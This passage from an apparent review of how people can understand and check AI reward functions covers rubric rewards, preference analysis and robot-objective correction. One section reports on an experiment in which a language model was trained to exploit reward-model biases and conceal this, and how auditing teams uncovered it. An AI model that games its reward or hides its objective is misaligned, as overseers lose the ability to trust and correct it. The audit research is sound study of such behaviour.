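The pitfall items are easy to misread. The researchers say they word these items positively, so that an answer earns credit for satisfying one. But in the published version of this rubric, the pitfall item describes the mistake itself and has a weight of −1. Anyone who confused the two conventions would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

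Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that comes with rubrics by physicians:

| Source of the reward in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
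| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Training on rubrics helped on a test marked with rubrics, as might be expected, but it also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's overall rating. To check the rubrics, the researchers gave judges pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and the other deliberately altered. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric.

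These results are more useful for training than for explanation. In the most successful version, which all three rubric rows in the table used, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody can see how much each item counted. A score that adds up fixed weights is easier to understand, but the researchers found it could be brittle. The category labels may not matter much, since a chatbot trained without them scored 38.8% and one trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%.

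The full set of rubrics is also far too long to read. One rubric has seven or eight items on average, but the medical dataset has 20,166 questions and about 155,000 items. Gunjal and colleagues tried a single generic rubric, which would be short enough to publish, but it did worse because it missed what particular questions required. Language models wrote most of the rubrics and applied all of them during training, so the experiments don't show whether a patient could learn anything from reading a few.

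Rubrics have since spread to tasks where a program can check the final answer. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, an automatic check of a maths answer doesn't assess the reasoning, but a rubric can penalise a bad step that happened to produce the right answer.

### Descriptions drawn from people's choices

If the reward model already exists and has only one score, another option is to describe the choices it learned from. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of choices into a short list of principles:

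1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the person's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as picking the more polite answer.
2. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the person's choice.
4. The program drops principles that hurt accuracy or rarely apply, and keeps the best few.

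To check the finished list, the researchers gave it to a language model and measured how many of the original choices the model could reproduce. Language models already agree with most people's choices, so the researchers also ran a harder test with every choice reversed. In that test, the list raised the model's agreement on unseen pairs from 27% to 66%. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering in the last two steps, the principles did no better than chance on reversed choices. A language model's explanation of why somebody chose an answer therefore needs to be tested, even if it sounds plausible.

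The researchers then checked 400 candidate principles for signs of bias and tested the suspicious ones on about 13,000 choices. "Pick the overly long answer" matched 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, and 58% in PRISM, a dataset from people in many countries. "Pick the answer with a numbered list" matched 73% in a third dataset, although it applied to only 12% of the pairs there. Findeis and colleagues warn that such principles may not be people's actual reasons. For example, someone who wants a thorough answer will often choose a long one.

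*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between answers rather than a language model's guesses. The researchers turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks such numbers into a few recognisable features, describes each difference with about four features out of 32. A language model names each feature based on five pairs where it is strong. The researchers keep the name only if a second language model can use it to label up to 300 new pairs and those labels correlate with the feature. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

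| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

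The preference for optimism is the closest of these to a reward for flattery. The preference against refusals is more worrying, because many of the refused requests were harmful. When the researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%, and its other abilities didn't suffer.

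The features predicted people's choices fairly well, averaging 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An ordinary reward model averaged 0.766. Some people in the Community Alignment dataset had written reasons for their choices, which the method never used. At least one active feature matched the written reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

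Three outside machine learning researchers read 47 of the features in this study and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. A layperson could easily misread some of these features, for example by taking the sustainability result as hostility to the environment. Three-quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that people were rejecting sustainability advice that had nothing to do with their question.

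Both methods describe the choices, but a reward model trained on those choices may learn something else. The methods also can't reveal a preference on a point where the two answers never differed. If no chatbot in the data admitted to a mistake, the choices can't show whether people would have liked such an admission.

### What lay readers preferred

Wojtowicz and colleagues gave descriptions of this kind to ordinary people, 450 in one experiment and 449 in another, but the descriptions were of the participants' own preferences rather than a chatbot's reward. Each person made 20 choices, either between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. A program fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and described the result in named dimensions such as emotional depth or privacy. Some participants could also correct the program's inferences after each choice, and later compared a summary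 that used their corrections with one that didn't.

People preferred the corrected summaries in all four conditions. In three of them, the corrections also made the model better at predicting people's choices, by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points. In the fourth, where people could only keep or remove statements about films, accuracy didn't improve (−0.7 points, not significant), but they still preferred the corrected summary by about a point on a six-point scale.

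These readers were experts on their own taste, yet they preferred a description of it that predicted no better. People would presumably find it even harder to recognise a wrong description of a reward model trained on strangers' choices.

### Experts looking for a hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, shows how hard it can be to work out a model's objective without an explanation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a bad objective and asked four teams to find it.

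The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving extra credit for chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases and trained it not to admit to this. The model learned a broader habit of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. It also exploited the five biases it had not been rewarded for exploiting, as well as new ones described in a news article in its prompt.

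To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to these supposed biases and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Hours with somebody working | Total researcher hours | Succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Network, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Network and training data | 6 | 10 | Yes |
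| 4 | Conversation with the model only | 14+ | 70+ | No |

Each time measures how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases. In Team 1, a single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and checked which features became active. One feature concerned reward model bias and led the researcher to the made-up documents. Team 3 wrote the start of a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and had the model continue it. The continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the training data. Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

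Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all three found documents that spelled out the biases, and real training data may contain nothing so explicit. The teams also differed in size and experience, so we can't tell from their times which tools work best. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model for other researchers to practise on, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

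Like Team 4, a chatbot's users can talk to the model but can't search its training data. They also lack the team's expertise and the 70 hours it had. They will probably learn what the model was rewarded for only if the developer tells them.

### Whether the model pursues the rubric

If Anthropic had published the 47 rewarded behaviours as a rubric, every item would have been accurate, and a careful reader would have expected chocolate in the recipes. But the model also tended to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five behaviours that training never rewarded. A reader could not have predicted this from the rubric, just as nobody could have predicted from "ten points for the coin" that the CoinRun agent would run past the coin.

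This model was an extreme case, because the researchers had taught it about the biases beforehand. Without the made-up documents, it showed much less of this behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn an objective its rubric doesn't mention, but it doesn't show that most models do.

An ordinary rubric can have the same problem on a smaller scale. After training on questions like the bicarbonate one, a chatbot may have learned to choose safe doses, or it may have learned that the judge tends to reward a partial dose followed by a warning. The chatbot would earn full marks on that question either way, and a patient can't tell from the rubric which lesson it learned. A developer could find out by asking the chatbot about patients for whom a partial dose would be wrong.

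## Testing whether people can detect a wrong objective

A patient could understand every line of the bicarbonate rubric without noticing that a dangerous dose still earns 0.38. The quizzes described earlier wouldn't reveal that oversight, because they test how well people understand the reward function the agent has. To detect a fault, people also have to compare that function with what they want, usually without any hint about where to look.

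### Four kinds of mistake

| Mistake | In the delivery robot | What could reveal it | What would hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Noise loses 1 point a second, and the baby's parents would make it 7 | The list of weights, or two routes with their scores | A video of one delivery |
| Missing component | Spilling the tea loses nothing | A complete list of components | Reward bars |
| Poor proxy | "Closeness" counts only seconds within a metre | The measurement, printed next to the name | The name alone |
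| Right in familiar homes, wrong in new ones | A learned reward penalises passing sofas, because the people in the training homes were always sitting on them | The score for passing an empty sofa | Scores from homes like the training ones |

The parents can't tell from a reward bar alone whether a weight is wrong, because the bar shows the weight multiplied by the amount. A noise bar of −6 could mean six loud seconds penalized 1 point each or one loud second penalized 6 points.

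Bars are even less help with a missing component. On the hall route they add up to −47 whether the cup arrives full or empty, and nothing about the chart looks incomplete. A video can show a spill if one occurs, but the owner then has to guess whether the robot loses no points for spilling or loses some and spilled anyway. *Robots That Know What to Ask* raises the same general problem, that people who watch a robot act out a plan have to work out what is wrong themselves. The owner probably has the best chance of noticing the omission when shown a complete list of components and asked directly, "What would you mind the robot doing that isn't on here?"

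A manufacturer could expose a poor proxy by showing an owner two deliveries with the same closeness score. In one, the robot moves at walking pace and passes three metres from somebody. In the other, it rushes past at 1.1 metres. If the owner objects only to the second, they have found something the score doesn't measure.

Detecting a reward that is wrong only in new homes requires a scene, such as an empty sofa or a person sitting on the floor, that separates things that always went together in training. None of these explanations would have helped with the CoinRun agent, because its reward was correct.

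### Counting false alarms as well as hits

If a study shows people only faulty agents, researchers can't tell good judgement from general suspicion, because someone who objects to everything will catch every fault. The eight people who noticed the "paranoia" in the strategy game had all watched the same flawed agent, so the study doesn't show how many would have seen paranoia in an agent with accurate forecasts. The expert teams who audited a language model also knew there was something to find.

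A sound test mixes correct and faulty agents without telling participants how many there are of each. Participants decide whether each agent's objective is acceptable. Flagging a faulty agent is a *hit*, and flagging a correct one is a *false alarm*. Some participants, chosen at random, see the explanation, and the rest judge the same agents without it. Participants should also describe the fault they think they found, since someone might flag a faulty robot for the wrong reason, such as a penalty for driving on the rug that isn't in its reward function.

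Suppose 20 of 200 agents are faulty, and people flag 70% of the faulty agents and 20% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct agents | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| **Total** | **50** | **150** | **200** |

Only 14 of the 50 flagged agents (28%) are faulty. If half of the 200 agents had been faulty, a convenient split for a laboratory study, the same people would have flagged 70 faulty agents and 20 correct ones, and 78% of their flags would have been right. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because these people are right about 158 of the original 200 agents (79%), while someone who accepts every agent is right about 180 (90%).

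When faults are rare, reducing false alarms can increase the share of complaints that are justified more than catching every fault would. Halving the false alarm rate to 10% would raise that share from 28% to 44%, while catching every fault would raise it only to 36%.

Running the task without explanations first, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends, also shows what people can already do and what information would help them. The paper reanalyses earlier studies of other kinds of AI. In one study, where people judged the sentiment of a text, the explanations contained little that could improve on their unaided decisions. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions in another study, which asked them to detect deception.

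The error may be in the explanation rather than the agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move and judged whether the explanations contained anything made up. A test of reward explanations could include a few false ones to see whether people notice them.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) examines how well people without AI expertise can find the cause of a known failure. Noticing that something is wrong is a separate skill, which an owner at home needs before looking for the cause.

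### Whether a robot's trade-offs suit the user

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested whether people can detect wrong weights in a robot's objective. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) The robot had to carry a package through a building quickly, without hitting obstacles or intruding on private areas. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, to treat as their own priorities. The robot then proposed a route, and the participant judged whether it was the best one at those prices. In half of the scenarios it was, and in the rest the researchers had planned the route with different priorities.

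Everyone saw the robot's route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw one to three alternatives, each better than the robot's route in one respect, along with the robot's reason for rejecting them.

Suppose the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. At $1 a second, the time saved is worth $300. If the participant's list prices a collision at $500, the extra collisions cost only $200 and the robot has chosen badly. If the list prices a collision at $1,000, they cost $400 and the robot is right. The explanation lets the participant check the robot's choice with a short calculation instead of searching through every route in the building.

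The researchers recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 99, who each judged three routes. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it, because odds aren't probabilities. It doesn't give hit and false-alarm rates, but its regression implies roughly these for a typical participant and question:

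| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 44% | 75% |
| False alarms | 32% | 11% |

If these rates held for the 200 agents above, about 13% of complaints would be justified when people saw no explanations, and 43% when they did. The share rises because people with explanations raise fewer false alarms and detect more wrong objectives.

The conditions were favourable, though. Participants had already completed more than 50,000 tasks on the site and passed a test on using the price list. Few owners could put a dollar value on a second of being crowded, let alone a consistent one. Participants also judged routes, and a wrong weight can still produce the right route, as it did with the delivery robot's closeness penalty. Every alternative differed in time, collisions or intrusiveness, so the method could not have revealed a concern outside those three.

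Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Accuracy also rose, so some of the added confidence was justified. More worryingly, people were less accurate about routes that didn't match their priorities but no less confident (p = .89). Without explanations, they did slightly worse than chance on those routes, apparently without realizing it.

### Picking the better of two reward functions

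The 11 practitioners in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* had an easier job in one respect, since they only had to choose between two reward functions. The agent moves around a small grid and should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and were asked to pick the function that best reflected it. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that function did better at the task.

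When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half did no better than chance, even though all 11 had done research in reinforcement learning. Six participants spent more time on the bare functions than in the other conditions and still chose less accurately.

Accuracy rose to 93% when each function came with an alignment score, and to 95% when participants also saw a plot of the rankings. The score compares the reward function's ranking with the expert's, pair by pair. If there are no ties, it is

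(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

The paper's example has four possibilities for a car. Driving safely earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and crashing earns −50. The fourth is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

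Participants in this study could succeed by picking the function with the higher score, so the score probably accounted for most of the detection. A layperson could do the same, which is an advantage, but someone has to rank the trajectories first. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own measure of success, so it had none of the hesitation or inconsistency of a real person's ranking. In this small task, scores based on 12 trajectories closely matched scores based on 1,200, and 12 clips would be manageable for a family with a delivery robot. The researchers warn, however, that a set of trajectories from one part of the task can miss faults elsewhere. If the robot never spills anything in the 12 clips, the score can't reflect what the family thinks about spills.

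The discouraging 65% result seems more likely to carry over to lay users than the 93% result. If trained researchers can barely tell which of two formulas is better, a household is unlikely to manage it by reading weights. The study also couldn't measure false alarms, because one of the two functions was always the right answer. An owner with one robot has to decide whether its objective is good enough, and both functions in a pair could fail that standard.

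Engineers can use other checks besides a score. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes earlier work that found major flaws in hand-written reward functions for self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks for such functions. A manufacturer could run checks like these before asking customers to look for any remaining flaws.

### How few questions could settle it

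A test can put questions to the robot instead of asking a person to study its reward. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test. The goal is to find the shortest set of questions that every acceptable robot passes and every unacceptable one fails. In the strictest version, a robot is acceptable if its policy is the best possible under the human's reward function.

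The method turns the human's reward function into the kind of constraints used for choosing demonstrations, removes the redundant ones, and checks that the robot's weights satisfy the rest. In this test, however, the best action must score strictly higher than each worse one. If ties were allowed, a robot whose weights are all zero would pass, even though its reward doesn't rule out any behaviour.

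In one example, the human's reward function gives 50 points for reaching a goal, deducts 1 for each ordinary square and deducts 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to test whether the robot has the same objective. One is whether it would rather finish than visit more ordinary squares, and the other is whether it prefers ordinary squares to water.

If a delivery robot faces only the two routes from the first section, a tester needs to ask only whether it would take the hall or the living room. The robot that ignores people would rightly pass until somebody cleared the toys off the floor. A test can be this short partly because it covers a particular environment. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must construct the environments the proof requires and obtain the robot's complete policy in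 both.

A tester who can only ask what the robot would do in a given state can't be certain that its objective is right, because the robot might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the states. The most accurate was to take one of Brown and Niekum's demonstrations for teaching the reward and ask the robot what it would do at each step of it.

All of this assumes the person can write down a reward function. If they can't, software can ask them to compare trajectories, estimate the reward weights from their answers, and use them to generate the test. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, accuracy improved little beyond 50 comparisons. One test classified every robot correctly with six questions selected from 100 comparisons. When real people supplied the comparisons in a pilot study, the resulting test was 72% accurate, but that figure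 doesn't show how many of the errors were bad robots that passed.

The approach suits lay users because they only have to say which of two drives they prefer. Its main weakness is that it assumes the person and the robot judge behaviour by the same features. Brown and colleagues point to methods that let a robot recognise when its features can't account for what a person tells it, and they argue that even an imperfect set of features can produce a useful test. But this test would leave out spilled tea, just as the teaching clips did.

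### Rules that allow something bad

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether people notice a missing component used rules instead of rewards. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for stating what must happen and when, such as "reach the study within 40 seconds and never come within a metre of a person". Researchers often recommend it on the grounds that people can read the rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

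The experiment tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team's plans. The rules were valid only if every plan that obeyed them would win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that some plans could obey them and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases. The rules appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

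Participants judged an average of 45% of the rule sets correctly (SD = 20 percentage points). Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid rules (d = 0.82) but usually missed the fault in rules that allowed a loss (d = −1.12).

Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Owners could easily do the same with the delivery robot's list. They might imagine a quick, smooth, quiet delivery in which the robot keeps its distance and arrives with a full cup. They would notice the fault only if someone also imagined a delivery that scores just as well but arrives with an empty cup.

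Plain English didn't help, although participants preferred it to the other formats. The decision trees didn't help either, so a reward tree may not be readable just because it is a tree. The comparison is loose, though, because reward trees give points to moments, while the trees in this study stated conditions on whole plans. People who knew formal methods tended to do better, but the correlation was only 0.28.

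Participants were almost equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. The difference was statistically detectable but tiny (d = 0.09), and participants with relevant training were highly confident either way. A manufacturer therefore couldn't use confidence to decide whose approval to trust. The study had no group without the rules, so it can't show whether reading them made anybody more confident.

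Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several sets of rules is valid, to counter the tendency to say yes, and showing example plans next to the rules. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgements with active learning, a standard teaching method. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) removes formulas from the user's task. The user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it, so the method can search through millions of candidates. The method depends on correct labels, but judging one run is a much smaller task than judging every run a rule permits.

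### Mistakes that appear only in new places

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, try to find faults in a learned reward function before the agent encounters a situation where they matter. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data shows drivers always stopping for a person crossing with dogs, but never shows dogs alone. Several reward functions fit this data equally well. One rewards stopping for people or dogs, which is what the designers want. Another rewards stopping only when both are present, so the car might not stop for a stray dog.

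The method asks the learned reward function to account for a scene that is in the data, the person with the dogs. The answer is a score for the scene and a number for how much each feature contributed. In a later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), the same researchers give sample figures:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 |
| Dogs | 0.15 |
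| Person and dogs together | 0.50 |
| Other object | 0.10 |

The low figure for dogs suggests that the objective may be wrong, and no one has to film a stray dog on a road to get that figure. If the critic (whoever is checking) rejects the explanation, the system presents an explanation of another reward function that fits the data, and the critic picks the better of the two. The system then drops the candidate reward functions that conflict with the critic's choices and repeats the check.

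More data of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem. In the experiments, ordinary learning from ranked trajectories stopped improving after 128 trajectories for simple rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because additional trajectories came from the same limited set of situations.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks whose test environments differed from the training ones. The table shows the average reward the agents earned in the test environments when the feedback consisted of choices between explanations. The gradient explanations show whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, while the saliency maps show only how strongly it affects the reward.

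| Task | No explanations | Gradient explanations | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

In the task with dogs, feedback on saliency maps produced a much worse agent than no explanations did. The maps correctly showed that dogs were important, but not whether the car should seek them out or stop for them. For a linear reward, a single perfect gradient explanation reveals every weight, while a perfect saliency map reveals only the sizes of the weights. With five features, that can leave 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of plus and minus signs.

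These are good results for the method, but the feedback came from a simulated critic that used the true reward function, and the 2023 paper reports no human participants. The 2024 paper allows for a human or automated critic and describes such checks as simple and effective for non-experts, but it doesn't include a user study either.

The job would be much harder for a person than it was in the simulation. The neural-network tasks used 256 choices between explanations, which would take nearly an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. The person would also have to judge that 0.15 is too low for dogs, even though the car behaves well in the scene shown. Given how readily Siu's participants approved faulty rules, many people would probably accept it. The linear version also assumes that the critic is always right. It assigns a probability of zero to any reward function that conflicts with the feedback,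 so one careless answer could permanently rule out the correct function.

Turning the numbers back into scenes could make the simulated critic's task easier for people. Most people would have trouble with "dogs 0.15", but almost anyone could say whether the car should stop for a lone dog, and the system could then show whether it would. The delivery robot's manufacturer could do the same with an empty sofa. An owner who learns that the robot loses 4 points a second for driving past one needs no training to see that something has gone wrong.

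## Letting users correct the objective after an explanation

An owner who spots the penalty for passing an empty sofa still has to get that penalty removed. If the reward is hand-written, somebody can change the weight. If the robot learned its reward from people, the usual remedy is more evidence, such as another demonstration, a choice between two deliveries, or a push that moves the robot off its path. In each round, the robot communicates what it has learned or where its estimate is uncertain, the person responds, and an algorithm re-estimates the reward.

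Some of this communication is unplanned. A person who pushes a robot arm towards the table and feels it push back can guess that the robot hasn't learned the task correctly. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) calls this implicit communication. In explicit communication, designers build a signal for the purpose, such as a sentence, a picture of critical situations, or a wristband that vibrates when the robot is uncertain.

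A 2025 journal survey finds that people tend to teach better and trust the robot more when they can see what it has learned. The finding about trust is hard to interpret because some studies measure trust with questionnaires and others by counting how often people intervene. The survey also notes that algorithms that need fewer answers save people time but give them fewer chances to notice what the robot has learned incorrectly.

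### Finding the feature that the teacher neglected

Suppose an owner teaches the delivery robot by steering it to the study four times, concentrating on not bumping into the furniture:

| Delivery | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Seconds within a metre of a person | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8.67 |

The owner seems to have been careful about jolts. How close the robot comes to people varies widely, either because the owner doesn't mind closeness or because the owner minds it a great deal but couldn't attend to everything at once. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the owner doesn't mind and gives closeness a small weight, so the robot may well drive past the sofa.

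In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu treat this variation as a reason to ask. Their method has five steps:

1. Calculate how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations by teachers who did or didn't care about the feature. (Jolts and seconds have different scales, so the raw variances aren't comparable.)
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern, after a language model has removed features that a typical person wouldn't care about in this task.
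4. Name those features and ask for more demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Re-estimate the reward from the old and new demonstrations together.

The last step uses a model of how likely a person is to demonstrate a given trajectory:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ fᵢ)

As before, f is a feature and w is its weight. The new number, β, represents how carefully the person attended to that feature. If β is 0 for closeness, the closeness term disappears whatever its weight, so the robot can't learn that weight from the demonstrations. The method therefore gives closeness a low β in the first four deliveries and every other feature a high one. It reverses this for the deliveries after the robot's question.

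The researchers first tested the method on simulated people teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. Demonstrating the features the method picked generally improved the reward more than demonstrating randomly chosen ones. But when the teacher neglected the cup's height above the table, the robot did well from the start, probably because paths that satisfied the other three objectives also tended to stay low.

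### Whether naming the feature helps

The same paper reports an experiment with a real robot arm and 12 participants who had moderate experience operating robots. They guided the arm by hand as it carried a mug, and they knew all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. In each of three conditions, every participant gave three demonstrations when the robot had neglected distance to people and three when it had neglected distance to the laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of starting demonstrations and re-estimated the reward.

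| Condition | What happened before the demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | The robot only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Rollout | The robot acted out its current plan | −0.016 |
| Explanation | The robot named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001). The gain was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best trajectories, but in the other two conditions the extra teaching made the learned reward slightly worse.

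After watching the robot, people often misidentified the neglected feature and put their effort into something else. When the robot named the feature, nearly everyone said they emphasised it.

However, most of the benefit seems to have come from how the algorithm used the demonstrations. Only the explanation condition used the special β values, because the robot hadn't told people what to focus on in the others. When the researchers re-estimated the reward from the same demonstrations without those values, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used the special values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183), though the trend still favoured explanations. With only 12 people, the study can't rule out that naming the feature improved the teaching, but it suggests that knowing what a demonstration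 is about matters at least as much as getting a better one.

The researchers also supplied the feature named in each explanation, so it was always the right one. Participants were told to care about all four objectives, so the experiment never included a feature that varied because someone didn't care about it, which is one of the two cases the method is meant to tell apart. The researchers suggest first asking people whether an uncertain feature matters to them, and collecting demonstrations only if it does.

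Workload did not differ significantly, averaging 28.1 with no guidance, 28.3 after a rollout and 25.6 with an explanation. The trend towards lower workload with rollouts, mentioned earlier, does not appear in these overall averages. Five people preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance. Some who liked the rollout found it easier to fix a path they could see than to act on a description.

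### Choosing between clips instead

Asking for more demonstrations means asking people to repeat a task they already found difficult. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers instead have the robot show the user two clips and ask which is better. The algorithm starts with an estimate of how likely different reward weights are, called a *prior*, and picks the pair of clips for which the user's answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

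An ordinary prior assumes that the first demonstrations are accurate, so the early questions go to correcting the resulting mistakes. The *informed prior* keeps what was learned about features that were demonstrated carefully, discards what was learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulations, it performed 13.0% better than the ordinary prior after five questions and 11.3% better after ten.

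The user study crossed the two priors with the presence or absence of an explanation. Each of 12 participants tried all four combinations, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features every time. The explanation named the feature and asked the person to focus on it when comparing the clips. The researchers tested six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward | Supported (p < .001) |
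| Explanations improve the learned reward | Supported (p < .001) |
| Explanations make questions easier to answer | Supported (p = .002) |
| Explanations make the purpose of questions clearer | Supported (p = .026) |
| Explanations help people feel they can express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = .113) |
| People prefer having explanations | Not supported (p = .231) |

The informed prior and the explanation helped about equally, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also reduced average workload, from 24.7 to 17.6 with the ordinary prior and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the informed one. Answering questions was far less physically demanding than guiding the arm in the earlier experiment (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), but overall workload did not differ significantly between those two groups.

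This is stronger evidence for explanations than the first study provided, although the conditions again favoured them. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis and simulated the flawed demonstrations it started from. Participants also knew that the arm should stay away from the laptop, so they had little to decide when the robot asked them to focus on that distance. A family that hasn't decided how far away the arm should stay would find the request harder to answer.

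### Questions built from imagined preferences

A robot can also make its questions easier by choosing better clips, without explaining anything. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible sets of weights from its current belief and keeps a few that differ widely. It plans the best trajectory for each set, as if those weights were the person's true preference, then shows the person the pair of clips that should be most informative to compare.

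Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for each second near a person could be 1, 4 or 300. Asking the owner to choose between the two original routes would distinguish 1 from the other values, but not 4 from 300, because the robot would take the hall route with either penalty.

CRED can then search for an imaginary setting where the two penalties lead to different behavior, such as the earlier house where avoiding five seconds beside the sofa loses 30 points on the other features. At a penalty of 4 the robot would drive past the sofa, and at 300 it would take the long way round. The robot learns which penalty is right from the owner's choice between clips of the two routes. This resembles choosing demonstrations to teach people, except that here the robot is learning.

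Twenty-five people from a university campus compared CRED with two other ways of generating questions. They answered six questions per method in each of two tasks, carrying coffee over a cluttered table and navigating streets. The table shows medians:

| | CRED | Random trajectories in random settings | Best current guess, with some random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
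| Correlation with the true reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
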